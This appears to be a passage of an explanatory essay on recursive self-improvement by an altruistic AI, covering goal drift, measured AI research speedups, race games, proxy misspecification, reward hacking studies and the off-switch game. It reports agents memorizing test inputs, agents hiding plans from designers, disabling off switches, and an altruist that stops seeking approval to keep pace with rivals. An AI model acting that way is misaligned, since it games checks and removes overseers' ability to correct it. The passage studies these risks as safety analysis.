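Another doubling is worthwhile only if it takes less than half the remaining time. In the last column, the third doubling would take 40 of the remaining 70 periods, so the agent should stop after two. In the middle column, the agent never has to stop, because any number of doublings takes a total of less than 20 periods. This is the simplest form of Good's intelligence explosion. No physical machine could follow this pattern forever, but a few doublings would be enough to make a significant difference.

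When every doubling takes ten periods, the agent does best by doubling eight times. It helps nobody for the first 80 periods and does 5,120 units of good in the last 20. The total is much larger, but the beings who needed help earlier may have died before the agent starts helping.

Risk gives the agent a reason to stop much earlier. Suppose each doubling has a 0.9 probability of keeping the goal intact and otherwise reverses it, and that an agent with a reversed goal goes on improving and does as much harm as it would have done good. The expected total peaks at about 300 after four doublings and falls to about −700 after eight. Diminishing returns make the agent even more cautious. An improvement that adds only 5 percent to what the agent achieves is worth making only if the goal's probability of surviving it is above 1/1.05, or about 95 percent, even if losing the goal does no harm.

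### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI systems now help people build their successors, and researchers can measure how much faster this makes the work. If research went twice as fast, the next doubling in the table would take five periods instead of ten.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post by Anthropic, reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though Anthropic expects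 the true figure was lower.

Eight times as much code yields less than eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculates that researchers' output must still have more than doubled if the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant estimated that AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they remembered earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

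Anthropic also reports tests in which the goal stays fixed. In one, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI as much as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The company warns against reading these multiples as speedups of real training runs.

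Choosing a direction seems to be harder for the models than optimizing a given program. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. A judge that could see how the session turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

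The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

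The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

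Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

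These figures show that AI has shortened the next step, but not that each later step will be shorter still. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If the pace stays at twice the old one, the table's third doubling takes five periods instead of two and a half, and the total after three doublings is 640 instead of 660. The difference grows with every further doubling.

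Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had accelerated on three of its four capability metrics. The exception was based on a test that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. This may be because developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions, but the test also has only about a year of data on older models for comparison.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that the gains from self-improvement are concentrated in tasks whose answers a computer can check. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on the research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for a study, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and abandoning failed approaches. An altruistic agent would often face questions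 whose answers a computer can't check, such as whether a policy has made people's lives better.

### Measuring research judgment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this judgment separately from coding. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model under test described an experiment in words, and a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. The model then chose the next experiment. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on one processor or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, did the same job under the same limits without AI advice, and the models were compared with the best human attempt on each task.

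The main measure is how much computing a model needs to match a result. If an expert reaches a score after 20 hours and a model reaches it after 10, the multiplier is 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since.

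The quality of the final results doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period from 2023, with no acceleration. An altruistic agent would care about both quality and the number of experiments needed, because halving the experiments gets a treatment to patients sooner but doesn't make the treatment better.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had new ideas. They had an AI system label 540 final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs, and it found no component that was new to the research literature. It found none in the human experts' submissions either. The models were worse than the best experts at recognizing when an apparent improvement was only noise. When the researchers hid the scoring rule in four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.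 Nobody can give an altruistic agent an exact scoring rule for welfare, so its multiplier may be closer to 0.54.

### What greater ability cannot speed up

Faster research helps other beings only when the rest of the work keeps up, because the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the whole (Amdahl's law). Anthropic already has this problem because its models now produce code faster than people can review it.

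Suppose a new medicine takes four years to design and six years to test on patients. An agent that doubles its thinking speed cuts the design time to two years, so the medicine takes eight years instead of ten, and the agent's useful output rises by a factor of 1.25. Even with unlimited thinking speed, the trials would take six years, so the factor could not exceed 1.67.

This changes the earlier calculation. If ten periods of self-improvement multiply the agent's output by 1.25 instead of 2, the remaining 90 periods yield 112.5 units. Self-improvement is then worthwhile only if the agent keeps its goal with probability above 0.89, even if losing the goal does no harm. The same bottlenecks may not limit harm, because an agent that no longer cares about patients has no reason to wait for trials. If losing the goal still yields −180 units, the required probability rises to about 0.96.

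Better judgment can avoid some delays. If one in ten medicines that enter trials works, and a more able agent raises this to one in five, the same trials produce twice as many cures. An agent that can predict the result of an experiment does not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the error that remains because of unpredictable random variation.

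Other delays come from the outside world. According to Anthropic's post, even a more intelligent agent can't learn what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed, or hold an election sooner than a constitution allows. A vaccine still needs factories and a public that trusts it. An agent could try to avoid these limits by building its own factories or ignoring the institutions, but people often have good reasons for wanting a say in what happens to them.

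In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) observes that such bottlenecks matter less if self-improvement goes far enough. A much stronger version of today's models would still depend on people for most physical work unless it also controlled robots and built factories. Nobody knows how far self-improvement would go, so the limits Anthropic describes may be temporary.

An altruistic agent's most persistent limit may be its knowledge of what beings need. Thinking faster would not settle whether shrimp feel pain, because the agent would need new experiments and perhaps a better theory of consciousness. It can ask people what they need, but asking becomes less useful as the agent's options become harder for them to understand. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or to Turkey. The dog can show whether it would rather eat or go to the park,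 but it has no view on the move, even though the move will change its life.

### How long to wait

Waiting to make an improvement safer leaves people without the help that a better agent could give them. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that, on the total view, every year of delay in developing advanced technology loses an enormous number of the happy lives it could support across the reachable universe. He still concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of several decades loses a tiny part of the possible future, while a catastrophe could lose all of it. He estimated that reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

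In his later paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers what would be best solely for people alive now, who cannot wait ten million years. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive today will eventually die without a major advance in medicine. In many of his models, people should accept even a high risk of catastrophe. He often finds it best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

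A rough calculation shows why his two papers support different conclusions. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose an improved agent would prevent all of these deaths if it worked, but might kill all 8 billion people if it failed. Waiting a year would then mean up to 60 million preventable deaths, or 0.75 percent of the people alive. If the agent counts only people alive now, the wait is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of failure by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the agent also counts 8 trillion people who might live later, a reduction of less than 0.001 percentage points is enough.

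The assumption that the agent would prevent every death is optimistic. If it saved one million people a year, the threshold for those alive now would fall to about 0.0125 points, and waiting would look much better. An altruist also has to count animals. Farmed animals suffer during every year of delay, and they have just as much to lose as people do from an agent that stops caring about them.

Delay helps only if somebody uses the time to reduce the risk. Suppose safety work would lower the chance of failure by 5 percentage points in the first year, 2 in the second, 1 in the third and 0.5 in the fourth. If another year of waiting is justified only when it lowers the risk by at least 0.75 points, the agent should wait three years and then go ahead. An agent that gives full weight to future people would keep waiting long after that.

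### When another party may start first

An agent that waits may see someone else go ahead. Conitzer models this as a game in which two parties, such as companies or countries, each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of r to both parties. If both start, the damage may add up, or the second process may add no further danger.

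| Who starts | First party's payoff if risks add up | First party's payoff if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Only the first party | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Only the second party | −r | −r |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When the risks add up, the outcome depends on how large they are. At r = 1/4 both parties start and each gains 1/2. At r = 3/4 each party still does better by starting, whatever the other does, but when both start, each ends up with −1/2 instead of the 0 they would have had if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. At r = 3/2 starting is a mistake, because a party loses more by it than it gains.

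The game changes if the risks are not additive, for example because either every such process would end in disaster or none would. At r = 3/2, neither party should start if the other holds back. But if the other has started, the risk is already present, and joining in improves the outcome from −3/2 to −1/2. Conitzer compares the parties to neighbors in a duplex that may be so flammable that one candle would burn down the whole house. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but once one neighbor has lit one, the other is no safer for going without.

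Conitzer suspects that people could drift into this bad outcome through habit. After years of safely lighting tiny candles, the neighbors may keep lighting candles when the shops sell only large ones. AI developers are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead.

Conitzer's players each care only about their own payoff, whereas an impartial altruist would care about the sum of both. When the risks add up, each start brings a total benefit of 1 and a total damage of 2r, so an altruist starts only if r is below 1/2. At r = 3/4, two altruists would both hold back, and the Prisoner's Dilemma disappears. But altruism does not solve the flammable-house problem. At r = 3/2, if the other party has already started, starting too raises the combined payoff from −2 to −1. Two altruists who each expect the other to start will therefore both start, although both would prefer that neither did.

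The real situation probably lies between these cases. At r = 3/2, a selfish party that sees the other start should join if its own process would add less than two-thirds as much danger as the first. An altruist should join only if its process would add less than one-third as much. The excuse that somebody else will do it anyway therefore depends on how much danger a second process adds.

The game leaves out an altruist's fear that a rival who cares about nobody will win the race. This fear could push the altruist to start early. Any party that trusts its own motives more than its rival's could reason the same way, even if it is wrong about its motives.

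A reliable agreement would remove much of this pressure. Anthropic says in its post that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way that everyone could verify. It adds that verification is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever secretly continued could take the lead.

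## Where greater ability makes the results worse

An agent can keep its goal through every rewrite and still do harm if the goal was slightly wrong to begin with. Designers usually have to give an agent a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Suppose x and y are the resources that support people's health and their friendships, and true welfare is √x + √y. The agent's utility function counts only x. Both start at 5, and the agent can raise x only by taking from y. (The numbers are invented.)

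| Units moved from y to x | Proxy score (x) | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.16 |

A weak agent that can move only one unit does almost no damage, but an agent with the same goal that can move five units does about 58 times as much.

The problem may not appear in early tests. If x starts at 2 and y at 8, moving the first three units from y to x raises true welfare from 4.24 to 4.47. People who watched this stage would correctly conclude that the agent was helping, but further moves undo the gain.

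Greater ability can also reduce the loss. If the agent learns to turn each unit of y into more than three units of x, people end up better off than at 5 and 5 even after it has taken all of y. This is possible because losing every friendship makes people only 2.24 units worse off in the example. If that loss could be much larger, no realistic gain in health would make up for it.

### The omitted-attributes theorem

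*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. A person's utility depends on L attributes of the world, but a robot's utility function counts only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Both utility functions are continuous and increase with every attribute they count. Each attribute has a minimum value, and limited resources force trade-offs between attributes. The robot changes the world step by step until its utility approaches the highest possible value, or grows without limit if there is none.

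If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's utility function ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the function includes.

That might be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which the person ends up at or below any chosen level of utility, however low:

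- For every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.
- An omitted attribute can fall low enough. How low depends on the chosen level of utility.
- The robot pursues the same incomplete proxy the whole way.

The first condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Without it, the robot can fully optimize some incomplete proxy without lowering the person's utility to every such level. The condition holds, for example, if each attribute matters less and less as it grows, relative to the resources it uses.

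The second condition matters a lot for an altruistic agent. In the opening example, y cannot fall below zero, so welfare stops falling at 3.16. But if the designers left out farmed fish, the omitted attribute is how well those fish live, which could become far worse than neutral.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website with four equally weighted goals: advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, and the site's algorithm maximizes only the first two scores. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. The total can rise to 20, with all four at 5, but the algorithm keeps raising the first two until the scores are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The total is then about 14, lower than at the start.

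The theorem describes where such a process ends, but not how soon the decline begins. It also suggests two remedies. The robot could leave every omitted attribute as it found it, so that any gain in its score is a real gain, but this is difficult because nobody has a full list of what they left out. Alternatively, the person could replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most then. In the model, this guarantees improvement while some attributes matter more than others, but only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and does not block the updates.

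### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) approach the problem by counting information. They compare two robots. An untrained robot falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen objective may rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two outcomes.

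To keep a fully capable agent above that threshold, the designer must convey at least this much information about what people value:

bits ≥ D / p

Here D measures how far the threshold lies above what a random objective would achieve, and p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. If p is small, the designer has to cover many alternatives in case the first choice is out of reach.

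With a threshold of 0.5 and a score of 0.01 for a random objective, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, about as much as the text of a short novel. That would be easy to supply, so the result is alarming only if the real numbers are far more extreme. Marklund and colleagues think they are, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

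The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension allows generalization within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. Human values seem less fragmented, since someone who learns that torture is bad has learned something about a huge number of possible futures. The bound may therefore be much too pessimistic for a utility function built on a general rule about welfare, although a mistake in the rule would also apply everywhere.

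Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even a designer who can convey very little has some proxy that leads to better results than the untrained robot, as long as the agent optimizes it weakly enough. A moderately able agent can then do better than a helpless or superintelligent one with the same goal.

### Experiments with imperfect rewards

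Researchers have seen this in small systems. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings. In one, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of traffic instead of short journey times. Small models learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the motorway fast and left the passengers in those cars stuck.

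True reward fell as ability increased in five of the nine cases, and in four of them the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some level of ability. But in an arcade game, agents rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also scored more points as they became more able, so the faulty reward did no harm there.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then optimize a language model's answers to score well on it. Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones on its choices. They took the best of n answers according to a small model and looked up the large model's score. This "true" score rose, peaked and then fell, following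 the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's original behaviour, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

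Bigger language models gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar decline in training methods that use no separate reward model.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount, which does no harm because it still ranks every answer correctly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under a broad class of selection methods, true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

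The outcome depends partly on how large the rare errors are. In an invented example, an altruistic agent picks the plan with the highest estimated benefit. Each plan's true benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The agent's estimates are exact, except that one in 100,000 overstates the benefit by a random amount in the thousands.

| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan contains a mistake | Average true benefit |
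|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 6.8 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 5.0 |

The agent that searches a million plans does no better than one that picks at random. If every estimate were off by at most a small amount, the wider search would do at least nearly as well as a narrower one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves more generally that when very large errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a model can reach an extremely high proxy score with almost no true improvement, even under a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, optimization keeps producing real gains. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the errors have a heavier tail than the goal, the highest scores can even go with lower true value.

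Better proxies help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' kind of experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons between answers. The best achievable true gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the model may move from its original behaviour. In this simplest form, doubling the gain requires four times the logarithm, so a designer who began with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Raising K beyond what the data can support adds nothing and risks overoptimization. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the problem, but with diminishing returns.

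Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, may have run the experiment closest to an altruist's situation, because their questions had no simple right answer. They trained a model to give medical advice and had a weaker AI judge score it against written criteria. A stronger judge scored the same answers but played no part in training. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72 percent.

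Yang and colleagues then hid a random selection of the criteria at each step so that the model could not rely on satisfying any one of them. On science questions, this reduced the later fall from 21.5 points to 16.4. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias could not explain why its score fell while the other score rose.

Two other recent papers report similar results. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose answers grew longer and included more citations and legal phrases during training, while its accuracy on 320 questions fell by 43 percentage points. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning widened the gap between the reward that models could observe and a hidden measure of safety.

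Some evidence favours more capable models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, and stronger models did better on the hidden ones. But every model still scored lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, and the largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Instead of solving one task, an agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

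These findings are consistent if ability includes two things. A model that understands a task better finds the intended solution more often, while one that searches longer or trains harder against the same score also finds more ways to raise the score without solving the task as intended. Self-improvement would probably increase both, and nobody has measured which would matter more for an agent far more capable than today's.

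### A genie with a moral theory

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, take the problem to its limit. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years and enforce a set of moral principles throughout the universe. Somebody has to supply the principles, and nobody can change them afterwards. The genie has two important features: it can reshape almost anything, and it follows its instructions literally. Muehlhauser and Helm consider what it would do with several familiar theories:

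- Maximize pleasure: it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating its best experience forever.
- Maximize human pleasure: it alters people's brains so that lying still on the ground feels as good as anything can.
- Minimize human suffering: it painlessly kills everyone.
- Satisfy human desires: it rewires people to want something easy that causes no conflicts, such as lying on the ground.

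A list of rules does not solve the problem, because rules can conflict or fail to cover a case. A machine ordered never to harm a human has no permitted action if every option, including doing nothing, harms someone.

Desires are an especially difficult example for an altruistic agent because people's wishes conflict, and one person's success can be another's loss. A weak agent has to accept this and look for compromises, but a more capable one can remove the conflict by changing people so that their wishes are compatible.

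The thought experiment relies on the reader's horror at these outcomes. A committed hedonist could accept the first one as the best possible universe, just as some utilitarians might accept blissful machines replacing humans. Muehlhauser and Helm present the cases as appeals to intuition. Unless those intuitions are reliable, the cases don't support the claim that people value more than pleasure. Even so, a designer who shares the horror has good reason not to give a simple moral theory to an agent that nobody can stop.

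### Understanding what people meant

A natural reply is that a truly intelligent machine would know that people who asked for less suffering did not want to die. In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) argues that more intelligence helps an agent understand the world, including ethics, and so form better goals and plans. Özkural also objects that a machine told to maximize paperclips is badly designed, and that designers can add constraints or build useful AI that does not act on its own.

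Current language models usually interpret ordinary requests sensibly, so a literal-minded genie now looks like a poor description of how a capable machine would read an instruction. But the machine's utility function determines what it does with that understanding.

The agent that counts only x might work out, with complete confidence, that its designers also cared about y and forgot to include it. Its function would still give a score of 5 to leaving both at 5 and a score of 10 to moving everything to x. The discovery would improve its predictions, including its prediction that the designers will object, and it could use that prediction to hide what it is doing. Similarly, people can know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children and still use contraception without feeling that they have made a mistake.

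If the function instead refers to whatever the designers really valued, the same discovery changes the two options' scores to 4.47 and 3.16, and the agent leaves y alone. Greater understanding makes this agent better at helping, as Özkural expects. The assistance game relies on a goal of this second kind. So the reply works for agents that already want to do what people meant, but intelligence alone does not turn the first kind of agent into the second.

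The coding agents in *SpecBench* are a modest example. They had a specification that required the features to work together. Some probably failed to meet this requirement because the work was too hard for them, but that explanation fits the table of memorized test inputs less well.

### The off-switch game

If nobody can write the utility function perfectly, an altruistic agent might do more good by letting people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent would choose to allow this. In its model, a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for a human overseer to let it proceed or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the overseer but is unsure whether the plan is good for her.

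Suppose the plan does 100 units of good if it is safe and 100 units of harm if it is not, and switching off is worth 0. The agent thinks the plan is safe with probability p, which is at least one half. The overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is safe or not. The expected values are:

- Act at once: 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100
- Wait: 100p(1 − e) − 100(1 − p)e = 100(p − e)

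The agent should defer to the overseer exactly when the probability that the overseer is wrong, e, is less than the probability that the plan is harmful, 1 − p.

| Agent's confidence that the plan is safe | Act at once | Wait for a perfect overseer | Wait for one who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 60 | 55 |
| 90% | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| 99% | 98 | 99 | 94 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 95 |

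Waiting for a perfect overseer is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better whenever the agent has any doubt. With the fallible overseer, the agent stops deferring once its confidence passes 95 percent. If the overseer decides by tossing a coin, waiting is never better than acting, because her answer contains no information about the plan.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for the case where the agent's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

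gain from waiting = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r measures how strongly the overseer's approval depends on the plan's true value, and c is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. As the agent becomes certain, σ² shrinks towards zero and only the loss from being overruled remains. The paper's example of an uninformative overseer is a toddler alone in a self-driving car. The car knows it should drive safely to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

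Deference makes sense over a wider range when the stakes are higher. If an unsafe plan would do 1,000 units of harm, an agent that is 99 percent confident its plan is safe expects a net benefit of 89 units from acting and about 94 from waiting for the fallible overseer, so it should wait. With a possible harm of only 100 units, the same agent would have acted.

The game assumes that the agent is trying to help the overseer herself. An agent that cares about all sentient beings can learn from her decision only about things she understands and cares about. If she never thinks about shrimp, she will approve a plan that hurts them as readily as one that does not, so the agent can't learn from her decision whether the plan hurts shrimp.

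### When the agent becomes surer than its overseer

Self-improvement threatens this arrangement. As the agent learns more about what people want, it becomes more confident, while the overseer remains as fallible as before. Eventually the agent calculates that asking her does more harm than good.

An agent can be confident and wrong. Arguably, nothing is lost when its confidence is justified, because it then knows better than its overseer. But suppose it is 99 percent sure of its plans when only 60 percent of them are safe. It acts every time and achieves an average of 20 units per plan, when waiting for the fallible overseer would have achieved 55. The agent can't detect the problem from its own confidence, which would be just as high if it were right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that designers should avoid learning methods that ignore uncertainty, since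 an agent built on them may disable its own off switch.

The agent must also be uncertain about whether its utility function leaves something out. The agent that counts only health (x) can be completely and correctly certain about health and still be wrong to omit friendship (y). No amount of doubt about health would lead it to ask about friendship.

The agent may remain unsure about some questions however able it becomes. No experiment settles whether to maximize total or average welfare, and a stronger agent will consider larger and stranger plans. Its doubts give it a reason to defer only if the overseer knows better, and she may be just as unsure. The agent could help by explaining its plans and their likely effects. If this cut her error rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, the agent would defer until its confidence reached 99.5 percent. But she would be relying on the agent's account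 of its own plan, which is a weakness if the agent has something to hide.

Designers might instead make the agent permanently less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such an agent defers more and achieves less, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. They also point out that the overseer is the agent's only source of information in their game. A real agent might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself whether to stop.

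The most direct reply is to have the agent put accepting oversight ahead of its own ethical judgement. It would let people stop or correct it even when it expected this to reduce welfare, much as an official leaves office after losing an election she thinks the voters got wrong.

The case for such a rule rests on the designers not knowing whether they designed the agent well. Suppose mistaken interventions would prevent a well-designed agent from doing 5 units of good, while stopping a badly designed one would prevent 100 units of harm. If q is the probability that the agent is badly designed, the rule is worthwhile when 100q is greater than 5(1 − q), or when q is above about 5 percent. An altruistic agent that used the same value of q for itself would agree. But a badly designed agent might be sure that its values are fine, so the rule protects people only if the agent does not reconsider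 each time whether to follow it.

If the agent must accept correction from overseers, its choices no longer depend only on welfare, so its utility function is no longer purely altruistic. Its good behaviour also depends more on the overseers, who may be careless or cruel. A narrower rule reduces that danger by forbidding the agent to resist being stopped but letting it refuse harmful orders. Bad overseers could then deprive the world of its help, but they couldn't make it hurt anyone just by ordering it to. If correction includes rewriting its goals, however, they could turn it into an agent that obeys such orders.

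The rule is also hard to build. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe earlier attempts to add it to an existing utility function. At best, these made the agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. An agent that judges possible rewrites by welfare alone also has a reason to remove any rule that sometimes reduces welfare. For the rule to survive self-improvement, the agent would also have to judge its successors by whether they accept correction.

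### Competing with agents that help nobody

So far the altruist has had no rivals. Muehlhauser and Helm set aside the case of several AIs competing for resources and suspect that it would be even harder to predict. Simple arithmetic shows the main difficulty. Suppose two agents each start with 100 units of resources, which grow by 10 percent per period. The selfish agent reinvests everything. The altruist spends 3 percent of its resources on others each period, so it grows by 7 percent. (These rates are invented.)

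| Period | Selfish agent | Altruist | Altruist's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 50 | 11,739 | 2,946 | 20% |
| 100 | 1,378,061 | 86,772 | 6% |

The altruist is still getting richer, and if the two never interact, it can help more beings every year. Its shrinking share matters when they compete for the same land or energy, or when the stronger can take what the weaker has.

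The altruist could grow first and help later. If it reinvests everything for 50 periods, it keeps up with its rival and then has 11,739 units to spend. If it helps from the start, it gives away 1,220 units over the same time and has 2,946 left, a total of 4,166. Growing first yields almost three times as much. It has the higher expected yield even if the agent has only a 36 percent chance of keeping its goal for all 50 periods, assuming that losing the goal just wastes the resources and that helping from the start carries no such risk.

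Waiting harms the beings who needed help in the first 50 periods and got none. Like Freeman's AI, the agent may postpone helping forever unless it has a reason to start, such as slowing growth, an urgent need or a date fixed in advance.

Growth can become a faulty proxy too. If many versions of the agent compete and the richest make the most copies, a version that never starts helping will spread faster than one that does. After enough generations, most of the agents may be good at growing but have little interest in helping, which was the purpose of the growth.

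The altruist can grow as fast as its selfish rival if helping others earns it trade and trust worth 3 percent of its resources each period. Özkural goes further and argues that species able to collaborate are superior to any single individual, but this argument, like Waser's case for cooperation, gives little reason to help animals such as shrimp, which can't collaborate. A head start would also help the altruist, since with the same growth rates and 100 times its rival's resources, it could spend 3 percent on others for about 166 periods before the rival caught up.

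Accepting oversight can make the altruist fall behind, just as generosity can. If waiting for approval cuts its growth from 10 to 9 percent per period, then after 50 periods it has 63 percent of what an unsupervised rival has, even if it gives nothing away. An altruist that fears losing to a selfish agent will therefore have a reason to stop asking for approval.

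## Testing whether a trained system has and keeps such a goal

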